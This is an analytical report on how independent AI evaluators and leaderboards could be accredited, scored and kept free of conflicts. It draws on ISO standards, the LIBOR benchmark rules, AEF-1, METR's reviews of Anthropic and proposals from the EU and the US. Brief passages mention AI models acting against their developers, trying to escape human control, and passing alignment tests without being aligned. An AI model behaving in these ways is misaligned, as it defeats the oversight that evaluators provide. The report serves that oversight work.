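BIPM (2026), the international bureau for weights and measures, names ISO 17034 as one of the standards for the reference materials that national institutes certify. If an institute certified a set of AI tasks, ISO 17034 would be the natural standard to use.

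A site that compares submitted results partly resembles a proficiency-testing provider, which sends the same sample to many laboratories and judges how well each one measures it. The standard for providers is ISO/IEC 17043, and the British accreditation body UKAS lists LGC Limited as its provider number 0001. A leaderboard instead compares models, and is usually meant to keep the laboratory the same. It would become a proficiency test only if several evaluators tested the same model on it. The Every Eval Ever repository comes closer because it keeps conflicting results for one model side by side, but nobody gave those evaluators a common sample or common instructions.

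The new international organisation covers all of these activities. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* lists proficiency-testing providers and reference-material producers alongside laboratories and certification bodies.

### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

Proficiency-testing providers often report a z-score for each laboratory:

z = (x − x<sub>pt</sub>) / σ<sub>pt</sub>

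Here x is the laboratory's result, x<sub>pt</sub> is the value the provider assigned to the sample, and σ<sub>pt</sub> is the spread the provider considers acceptable. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning. If the score is 3 or more in either direction, the laboratory should find and correct the cause.

Suppose four evaluators test the reference model from the previous section, which has an agreed score of 120 out of 200 tasks, and the provider sets σ<sub>pt</sub> at 4 tasks.

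| Evaluator | Tasks solved | z-score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 118 | −0.5 | Satisfactory |
| Evaluator B | 127 | 1.75 | Satisfactory |
| Evaluator C | 111 | −2.25 | Warning |
| Evaluator D | 104 | −4.0 | Find and correct the cause |

The agreed score has an uncertainty of 2 tasks, which is large compared with σ<sub>pt</sub>. Providers can allow for this by dividing by √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 instead of 4. Evaluator C's z-score then becomes −2.0, on the border of a warning. Evaluator D's becomes −3.6, which still calls for action.

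High scores are harder to judge in AI evaluation than in chemistry. A water sample contains a certain amount of lead, so a result that is too high is as wrong as one that is too low. But an evaluator trying to find the most a model can do might get 136 because it wrote better prompts than anyone else, and its z-score of 4 would be treated as a fault even though its work was the best in the round.

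The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always grade answers in a comparable way, but says they may need different prompts and settings to get each model's best performance. A provider could therefore run two rounds. In the first, every evaluator would use the same prompts and settings, so a large difference in results would point to a fault in someone's system. In the second, every evaluator would grade the same saved runs, which would need no access to a model and little computing power, so small university groups could take part.

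Neither round would reveal a fault that all the evaluators share. If the provider takes the average of their results as the assigned value and most of them use the same faulty harness, an evaluator with a correct harness will look wrong. The assigned value should come from separate, careful work, such as grading by several experts.

### What the joint testing exercises found

The closest thing to such comparisons so far is a series of three joint testing exercises by members of the Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the first, in late 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether its answers about a supplied text contained made-up facts.

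Singapore led the second exercise, in which members tested two open-weight models in ten languages. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and automated graders' agreement with people also varied by language. The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, mainly to find problems in the testing methods. Its automated graders again disagreed with people more often in some languages.

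These findings support the Network's later advice to check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. They don't show which institute tests well, because the exercises pooled the members' work instead of scoring each member separately. Members with no documented model run also had no test results of their own to compare.

A proficiency test would give all ten members the same open-weight model and tasks, and hide each member's results from the others until everyone had finished. Members without their own computing resources would need some for the test. The Network currently plans to produce more guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

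### Rules for publishers after the LIBOR scandal

Laboratory standards are of little use to an organisation that publishes numbers supplied by others. Financial regulators had to deal with such a publisher after the scandal over LIBOR, an interest rate that determined payments on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, a panel of banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow money. LIBOR's administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

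Some banks skewed their estimates to profit from trades that depended on the rate, or to look healthier during the 2008 financial crisis. Barclays settled with US and British authorities in June 2012 for about £290 million. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published its Principles for Financial Benchmarks the following year. Several of the 19 principles apply directly to AI leaderboards.

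| IOSCO principle | What it would mean for a leaderboard | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, manage and disclose conflicts of interest | Disclose which ranked developers are customers or funders | OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath |
| Rank the kinds of input data by quality | Prefer the operator's own runs to submitted scores, and scores with logs to bare numbers | Scores that users added to Papers With Code |
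| Explain planned changes of method and consult users | Publish a draft rule before it takes effect | Arena's changing policy on private testing |
| Require a code of conduct for those who submit data | Make developers declare all runs and sign for the result | Meta's customised Llama 4 entry on Arena |
| Plan for the benchmark's end | Name a successor and a replacement test | The closure of Papers With Code |
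| Keep an audit trail for five years | Keep run records at least that long | Old scores whose settings nobody can now find |

A developer reporting its own score on a dangerous capability is in a similar position to a bank that submitted LIBOR estimates. The developer supplies the number, has an interest in it, and can influence it through choices that outsiders don't see. But an AI score comes from runs that happened, while a bank estimated the rate on a loan it might never take out, so an evaluation operator can ask for better evidence than LIBOR's administrator could.

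LIBOR was phased out despite the principles because too few banks were lending to one another in the way the rate assumed. Regulators eventually moved most contracts to rates based on actual transactions. For AI, this suggests that access to the evaluation runs is more valuable than rules of conduct for developers who submit scores.

IOSCO's principles are not law, although the European Union later passed binding rules on the same subject. IOSCO asked administrators to publish a yearly statement of how far they complied. A leaderboard operator could do the same immediately and at little cost, and critics could check the statement against the operator's behaviour.

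### What went wrong when laboratories tested software security

Cybersecurity laboratories have already applied ISO/IEC 17025 to software. The method for a security test includes tools and configurations that change constantly, and the test's result is often a verdict instead of a measurement. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) describes how TELIGENCIA Labs, an accredited laboratory in Tunis, dealt with these difficulties. At least one of the researchers works for the company, so this is partly an insider's account.

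An assessment of the laboratory found several weaknesses. Its procedure for checking results used a statistic called the normalised error, which divides the difference between two measurements by their combined uncertainty. That statistic makes no sense for results that are only "pass" or "fail". The laboratory had compared its verdicts with those of one other laboratory, which was more suitable, but had no plan to do so regularly. Clients were also filling in checklists that amounted to declaring their own products compliant.

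AI evaluators could easily repeat the mistake of using z-scores for categorical results. A z-score works for the number of tasks solved, but a grader's verdict on a single run is a category, such as pass or fail. Evaluators should compare these verdicts by how often they agree. They should also count dangerous runs wrongly passed separately from safe runs wrongly failed, because these are different faults in a grader.

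The laboratory also needed a decision rule, which specifies in advance what evidence is enough for a verdict and who bears the risk if the verdict is wrong. The study examined 41 security requirements for a connected product before and after a review that used such rules. The ambiguity index fell from 0.976 to 0.049, equivalent to going from 40 unclear requirements to 2, and 37 verdicts changed from "inconclusive" to "pass".

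Clearer verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, since a lenient rule would also turn many doubtful cases into passes. The researchers say their figures don't establish predictive validity. If nearly all of an AI evaluator's unclear cases moved in the direction its customer wanted, someone else should review a sample of them.

### Accreditation that already exists for AI

The most widely promoted form of AI accreditation covers how an organisation manages its AI work and does not involve checking a model's test scores. A certification body audits the organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers policies, responsibilities and risks. An accreditation body then checks the certification body against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In September 2025, the accreditation body UKAS reported that seven certification bodies, including BSI, Intertek and LRQA, were close to completing accreditation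 and that twelve more had applied. UKAS assesses certification bodies by watching them audit clients.

Buyers could mistake a company's accreditation to audit management systems for accreditation to test language models. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI, the British standards and certification company, launched several such schemes in October 2026, including one for the performance of language models. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers independent technical testing and lists accreditation by three bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 among the reasons to choose BSI. Those accreditations show that BSI can audit management systems. A buyer who wants accredited test results would need an ISO/IEC 17025 scope that names the language-model test.

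Some laboratories are accredited to test AI systems. In late 2024, a laboratory at Dong-Eui University in Busan added ISO/IEC TS 4213, on evaluating machine-learning performance, to the scope of its KOLAS accreditation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*. The test covers systems that sort inputs into categories, such as defective and non-defective parts. BixeLab, a biometrics laboratory, has US government accreditation to test whether systems such as face recognition work equally well for different groups of people. Biometric Update noted that this accreditation would expire within months unless BixeLab renewed it.

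BSI (2026) announced in March that it had also obtained temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body to assess biometric AI systems under the EU AI Act. The accreditation covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by physical or behavioural traits.

In June 2026, ANAB accredited an NVIDIA laboratory under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies (ANAB, 2026). The laboratory inspects robots and other machines controlled by AI. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the success of the companies it inspects because they build on the Halos safety technology it sells. ANAB's announcement describes the accreditation as independent verification of the programme's competence, consistency and impartiality, but a buyer who wants an inspector independent of the supplier needs to know that NVIDIA owns the laboratory.

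None of these accreditations covers tests of what a leading language model or agent can do. Standards bodies are working on standards that could support such accreditation. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) is a draft framework for designing assessment schemes for AI systems, and comments on it closed on 3 November 2026. The Korean research institute ETRI led work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI system testing. Smith, who chairs a consortium of accreditation, testing and standards bodies, says the consortium also aims for harmonised testing and mutual recognition of AI certificates. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory seek accreditation for a method it has developed and validated itself, so evaluators don't have to wait for a standard test.

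### Does accreditation make results better?

It is hard to tell whether accreditation improves results. If accredited laboratories get better z-scores than others, that could be because good laboratories are more likely to apply. A better study would follow the same laboratories before and after accreditation and send them samples disguised as ordinary customers' work, since staff take extra care when they know they are being tested. The figures from Tunis can't settle this, because they come from one laboratory and measure clarity instead of accuracy.

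Accreditation doesn't reliably prevent serious failures. The forensic laboratory in Washington, DC, held ANAB accreditation when its examiners concluded that one gun had fired cartridge cases found at two murder scenes. Outside examiners working for the prosecution disagreed. Prosecutors then accused the laboratory's managers of concealing that their own staff had reached conflicting conclusions. ANAB suspended the accreditation in April 2021 and withdrew it the next month.

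ANAB acted quickly once the accusations were public, but the error was discovered because someone else examined the same cartridge cases. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders grade saved AI evaluation runs, even when the operator is accredited.

Cost is an obstacle for small operators. ISO/IEC 17025 can apply to a laboratory of any size, but two researchers need many of the same written procedures as a company with fifty testers. A volunteer-based project such as SAfriSenti would have struggled to pay for them. A small operator can still adopt the most important requirements, such as validating its grader and keeping original records, and say publicly that no accreditation body has checked whether it meets them.

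The usual objection is that AI tests change faster than accreditation bodies can work. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, and UKAS's first group of certification bodies was still finishing the accreditation process 21 months later. A scope that named one version of an agent benchmark could be out of date before the certificate arrived. Accreditation bodies already partly solve this problem with flexible scopes, which let a laboratory adopt new versions of a method within agreed limits if it validates each one and keeps the evidence for assessors. This suits AI evaluation well because each new version of a grader needs validation anyway.

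Accreditation could also protect established companies. UKAS says the certification bodies it selects will help it shape how accreditation applies to AI management systems. Large companies have useful experience, but they benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Laboratories pay for accreditation and, in the United States, can choose among several accreditation bodies, so these bodies compete for customers. IAS, for example, advertises "prompt, personal service". Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, which is meant to stop them from competing by being lenient.

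Regulators and buyers could reduce large companies' advantage by opening proficiency tests to unaccredited evaluators. A university group that graded the same saved runs as accurately as a large company would have direct evidence of its competence at grading.

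## Rules and proposals for recognising independent AI evaluators

Accredited laboratories don't yet test what leading language models and agents can do. A developer that wants an outsider to check such a test usually chooses the evaluator, and readers have to judge whether that evaluator is independent. Several organisations have written or proposed rules that would help.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. In September 2026 it published an open letter on embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, is designing a scoring system for outside evaluators. In the United States, AI companies have signed a White House accord, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, wants a federal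 clearinghouse to assign auditors to developers.

| Scheme | Status | Who decides that an evaluator qualifies | What independence means | Who pays and assigns the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | The evaluator, by completing a checklist for each evaluation | The developer doesn't control the evaluator, which discloses its conflicts of interest | Developer and evaluator arrange it |
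| Letter on embedded evaluators | Proposal to companies | The developer | No ownership by AI companies, other significant business with them, or payment that depends on findings | The developer chooses, but funding must survive unwelcome findings |
| EU rules | Law plus a voluntary code; the scoring is only proposed | The developer now; the AI Office would score its choice | No managerial, financial or operational influence | The developer |
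| White House accord, as Anthropic applies it | Companies' pledge | The developer | No equity in the developer and no dependence on it | The developer |
| Clearinghouse | Proposal | The clearinghouse | Developers don't choose their auditors | Industry fees pay; the clearinghouse assigns |

All five concern people who test models or examine developers. None is designed for a site that only publishes other people's scores.

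### AEF-1

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation, so an organisation can meet them in one project but not in the next. The full standard is about 19 pages long and ends with a checklist. Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions on access, computing, time, autonomy and transparency. The standard also has clauses on control and conflicts of interest. The last column below gives a hypothetical example in which an outside evaluator repeats the 92-of-200 test.

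| Subject | Condition | How the repeat could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open-ended queries to the model at minimum, and ideally access to its internal workings | The evaluator may send only the developer's own prompts |
| Computing | Enough for repeated and exploratory tests | The budget covers one attempt per task |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | Access ends before the evaluator can rerun crashed tasks |
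| Autonomy | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present results | The developer insists on leaving out the graded fraction |
| Transparency | The evaluator explains its methods | The report doesn't describe the prompts |
| Control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | The developer owns most of the evaluator's shares |
| Conflicts | The evaluator clearly discloses those relevant to the evaluation | The report omits a team member's shareholding |

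Several of these conditions depend on words like "adequate" and "sufficient", and each evaluator judges for itself whether it meets them. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether ten days is enough. The checklist is more useful if the evaluator gives the number of days and attempts as well as ticking a box.

The organisations that wrote the standard are also its main users. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says in *Governance* that it founded and chairs the Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, SecureBio and HAL's team among the other founding members. The three early adopters linked in the Forum's letter are Transluce, METR and SecureBio. It is normal for practitioners to write their field's standards, but a completed checklist is still a self-declaration. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, which gives them more weight without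 making them law.

Adan and colleagues point out another limit of AEF-1, which is that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access for someone to assess its work. It can therefore help readers judge METR's reports, but it is of little use to an evaluator like Kenya's institute, which had no documented model run in the joint exercises.

### The letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside organisations to place evaluators inside their companies. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in response. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the head of Artificial Analysis, signed in a personal capacity. They set five conditions:

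1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts. No frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable models) owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
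3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, level of access and terms of work. They can also speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding continues in that case.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

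The first condition would probably exclude Arena, which sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. It could also exclude Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic already uses as an evaluator. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude models. Anthropic's own definition excludes evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting firm could easily meet that definition and still fail the letter's test of "other significant commercial business".

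The second condition would leave disagreements between evaluators visible, as Every Eval Ever does with conflicting scores.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has compared embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the government regulator, whereas an AI developer currently chooses its own embedded evaluators and can decline to invite them back. The fourth condition only partly addresses this problem, because a company can let an agreement expire without appearing to retaliate.

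### Conflicts that the AEF-1 checklist misses

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's twelve members were too closely tied to the AI industry for the public to regard them as independent. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman judges independence by whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence, and notes that METR's own conflict-of-interest policy contains a similar test.

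People involved with the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman answered on 3 December 2026, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, that the standard has large gaps, mostly in the content of its checklist.

| Type of conflict | What AEF-1 covers | A stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Current job with the developer or a direct competitor | A specific question | Exclude the person from the evaluation |
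| Recent job or consulting work | Only the general duty to disclose conflicts | Ask about a fixed period |
| Talks about a future job | Only the general duty | Disclose the talks, and take no part in the conclusions |
| A competitor's stake in the evaluator | Disclosure of the stake | Keep the evaluator from deciding conclusions about the rival |
| Donors' stakes in AI companies | No disclosure, according to Bak-Coleman | List large donors' known holdings |
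| Hope of being invited back | No remedy, according to Bak-Coleman | Let someone else assign the next evaluation |

The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about past ties as well. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

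Bak-Coleman found a case in which one member of an evaluation team was discussing a job with the developer while the report recorded "no" for simultaneous employment. The evidence came from the evaluator's own published disclosures, so the general duty to disclose seems to have brought out a conflict that the specific question didn't cover. But readers who looked only at the checklist would have missed it, and a less careful evaluator might not have mentioned it elsewhere.

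This is the most serious objection, because the reward would go directly to a person who helps write the conclusions. It is also the easiest to fix, since the Forum could add a question about the past four years and another about current job talks. A complete ban on former employees would be harder to justify, because people who have worked at a developer often know best how an evaluation can go wrong.

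**Competitors as owners.** AEF-1 bars "the system provider", meaning the developer whose model is being tested, from controlling the evaluator. A rival developer could control the evaluator without breaking that clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose the rival's equity. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or that it still holds the stake.

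The Forum's letter already goes further than AEF-1 by applying its first condition to ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, not only the one under evaluation. It doesn't specify how large a stake counts as ownership. Two US heart associations' policy for guideline panels offers a workable rule for smaller stakes. A panelist with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

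**Donors' holdings.** A charity's money may come from someone who owns shares in an AI company. Bak-Coleman compares this to an oil company's shareholders funding an environmental inspector. The comparison explains why the public might be suspicious, but the influence is less direct than in the job example. The donor would have to care about a particular finding and make that known, or the evaluator would have to guess what the donor wanted. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that a donor's holdings have changed any result, and says the concern is the structure and how people perceive it.

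Evaluators can't easily avoid the problem by changing funders. If they refuse payment from developers, they depend more on donors, and many donors interested in AI safety made their money in technology. Disclosing large donors' stakes would at least let readers notice if an evaluator consistently favoured one company.

### What developers can remove from a report

An evaluator with no financial conflict can still lack control over what the public reads. METR published three reports on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, each with a statement of what the company could change. METR (2026) summarised a pre-release test of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's written argument that its models were unlikely to cause serious harm by acting against their developers'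 intentions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

| Published | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests of its own | Review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final text |
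| 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| 5 November | High access to the company | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the strongest powers over the October review but redacted nothing. The review drew on a single document, so it probably contained less that the company considered secret. The November assessment drew on much more material and had more redactions. A lack of redactions is therefore weak evidence of openness unless readers know how much the evaluator saw.

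Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". More generally, Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. These reasons are plausible, since a company that described exactly how AI had sped up its research would be showing its rivals how to do the same. But the company also benefits if embarrassing evidence is withheld on the same grounds, and outsiders can't check whether it has been.

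METR had negotiated a partial remedy. It could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew they were being asked to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence.

These terms let Anthropic redact anything non-public, so they were still looser than those in the Forum's letter, which limits redactions to protecting intellectual property, privacy, customers' information, security and public safety, and requires a time limit on the process. Anthropic's stated reason might count as protecting intellectual property, so the main practical difference may be who has to justify a redaction. With a fixed list, the company has to name a category, and the evaluator can object.

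A veto is worse than redaction because readers may never learn that a report existed. In a made-up example, 30% of models are dangerous. An evaluator correctly gives an unfavourable verdict on 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly gives one on 10% of the safe models. If the developer hires one evaluator and the verdict is favourable, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 9%:

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

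If the developer hires three evaluators whose errors are independent and publishes only a favourable report, a dangerous model gets at least one such report 49% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>). A safe model almost always does. The chance of danger given a favourable report is about 17%, nearly twice as high as with one evaluator, even though all three are honest. Arena's private testing creates the same kind of selection. The remedy, similar to preregistration, would be for the developer to announce each evaluator before the work begins.

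METR's independence was limited in a different way in the September summary, which relied partly on Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, along with answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests itself, with access to the model over ten business days. It worked under an unpaid agreement, which removes one conflict of interest, and it judged the evidence itself. But anyone who needs the provenance of one of the 212 scores still has to trace it to Anthropic.

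### The EU's rules and its proposed scoring system

Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale) to evaluate those models, and to assess and mitigate the risks. It doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator. The expectation that they do so comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply. Those who don't sign have to show compliance in another way.

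Under the Code, a signatory's own staff and adequately qualified, independent outsiders both evaluate a model. The signatory doesn't need outsiders if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The Code also expects evaluators to have appropriate access to the model, but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

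The second exception makes the definition of "qualified" important. If the standard is too low, a developer can hire a friendly evaluator with little expertise. If it is too high, a developer can say that nobody qualifies and rely on its own tests.

The AI Office is trying to define the standard with a system that would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In June 2026 it published the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invited experts to a workshop on the subject. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the AI Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations at the online workshop on 15 July. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational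 influence.

Participants mostly liked the proposal but raised concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response on 21 October and describes it as its current view, which may change as the field develops. A European evaluator can therefore prepare for these criteria but can't yet claim an official score.

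Any system for recognising evaluators has to settle whether expertise can make up for a lack of independence. If each is scored out of 10 and the scores are added, an evaluator with 10 for expertise and 2 for independence gets the same total as one with 6 for each, though the first may be unsuitable for a safety decision. A minimum score for each would prevent high expertise from making up for very low independence. The AI Office should also publish the separate scores, because a reader might accept a less independent evaluator for a routine software test but not for a test of dangerous capabilities.

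The AI Office chose the workshop's participants partly for their experience of evaluating these models, so some may later be scored under rules they helped shape. The field is small, and it would be hard to write the rules without their expertise. Publishing each organisation's comments would show whether established evaluators had asked for criteria that favour them.

### US laws, pledges and bills

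California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved, and it can report that it used none. The law, as passed in 2025, makes outside evaluation more visible but doesn't set up a body to decide which evaluators are independent.

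New York's RAISE Act also focuses on developers' published safety plans and their reports of serious incidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) cites both laws and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 as reasons to expect evaluation to become central to AI governance.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, which signed it. Anthropic has since given a METR team employee-like access and begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic chose these organisations itself. A regulator judging whether a company has kept the pledge will need a definition of independence from another source, such as AEF-1 or the Forum's letter.

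The US federal bills on this subject have not become law. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, covers them alongside state bills, executive actions and industry plans in its guide *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). In a companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the group warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, if a law shielded a developer from lawsuits once an approved evaluator had signed off on a model, the developer would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient approved evaluator.

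### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation's proposal aims to prevent that kind of shopping around. Congress would create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse under direct government oversight. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, support auditors with fees from AI companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which developer. The proposal is partly modelled on financial auditing in the United States, where an independent board with government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies.

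The clearinghouse's assignment of auditors is the most important part of this plan. A developer that picks its own auditor can drop one that reaches an unwelcome conclusion. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors, an auditor's next job wouldn't depend on that developer's goodwill. This would address Bak-Coleman's objection about future access, which no disclosure form can fix. It goes further than US financial auditing, where public companies still choose their own accredited audit firm.

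The clearinghouse would not remove the other conflicts of interest. An auditor could still hope for a job at the developer, and a competitor could still own part of the auditing firm. If only three firms can test a model for a particular danger, the clearinghouse may have to assign one with a known conflict or leave the audit undone. It would need rules for when auditors must step aside, and money to train new firms. Its plan to support new auditors with the fees would help with training, but only after several years.

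Companies that can opt in to the fee arrangement may also be able to leave it, and the most dissatisfied might withdraw their funding just when an audit has found something serious. Multi-year commitments would reduce this risk, and so would a rule that government agencies buy AI systems only from participating developers.

Politics could also affect the clearinghouse. The Federation wants private auditors to do the work partly because two Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* weakened the authority of agencies' legal interpretations in court, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A federal clearinghouse could face the same pressure through its own leaders, so it would matter a great deal who appoints them and who can dismiss them.

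The Federation overstates its case when it says that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests by developers or vendors they select. Government institutes test leading models, and Epoch AI and others run their own tests on publicly available models. The statement is closer to the truth for unreleased models and for a developer's internal practices, which outsiders can examine only if the developer gives them access.

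Developers prefer to keep more control over the process. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process in which developers assess their own safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessments can support this, for example by confirming that the developer's tests measure the right capabilities. A clearinghouse could fit into such a process because it would only choose the auditor, and the developer would still make the final decision.

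### AI Assurance Levels

The schemes so far assess evaluators or their working conditions. Another proposal grades how much confidence an audit can give, using four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, along with a comparison of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep but secure access to non-public information. The levels range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

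According to a summary by the security firm RockCyber, the recommendations set AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They describe AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The 92-of-200 case shows how the levels differ. An auditor who visits for two weeks could read the run logs, recalculate the score and find the 12 crashed runs, but might never learn of an earlier set of runs that the developer had deleted. An auditor with continuous access to the computing records could compare them with the list of declared runs and ask about any runs missing from the list. If a report is labelled only "independently audited", readers cannot tell which of these audits took place.

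A high level would mean that the auditor had a better chance of finding out whether a model is safe, not that the model is safe. Rules on conflicts of interest would still be needed, because a friendly auditor can write a favourable report even with excellent access.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready for auditing in this sense. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

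This objection applies much more to some claims than to others. A competent auditor can check today whether a model solved 92 of 200 specified tasks, but judging whether it is unlikely to undermine its developer means interpreting incomplete evidence. METR acknowledged after its November assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When evidence is that ambiguous, as much of it as possible should be published even if the evaluator is approved, because other experts might interpret it differently.

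### Organisations that only publish scores

HAL's team could complete an AEF-1 checklist for its leaderboard to inform readers about the team's funding and access. The checklist probably would not have revealed the ungraded airline runs, because AEF-1 covers the conditions an evaluator works under, not the correctness of its software.

A site that only collects finished scores has even less to declare under these schemes. IOSCO's principles for financial benchmarks fit such a site's conflicts of interest better than any of the rules for evaluators do.

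Still, a publisher could pass on what these schemes reveal about the people who ran each test. Every Eval Ever's format already marks whether the developer or a third party did so. A few more fields would let readers tell a free evaluation from a closely controlled one. If an outside evaluator repeated the hypothetical developer's test, the entry could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Third party, chosen by the developer |
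| Payment | Fixed fee from the developer, agreed before testing |
| Announced before testing | Yes, on 25 May 2026 |
| Developer's rights over the report | Could redact task content, but not the score |
| Redactions | Two, both described in the report |
| Staff ties in the past four years | One team member previously worked for the developer |
| Other AI companies' stakes in the evaluator | None |

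## Deciding whether a published score can support a safety decision

A reader with a full record of an evaluation, including the evaluator's ties to the developer, still has to decide what the score justifies. A company choosing a coding assistant can act on a result that would be far too weak to justify releasing a model with dangerous capabilities.

### A procedure in seven steps

Taking the steps in this order saves work, because a failure at an early step makes the later ones pointless. For example, if the score belongs to a different model from the one being assessed, there is no need to calculate its uncertainty.

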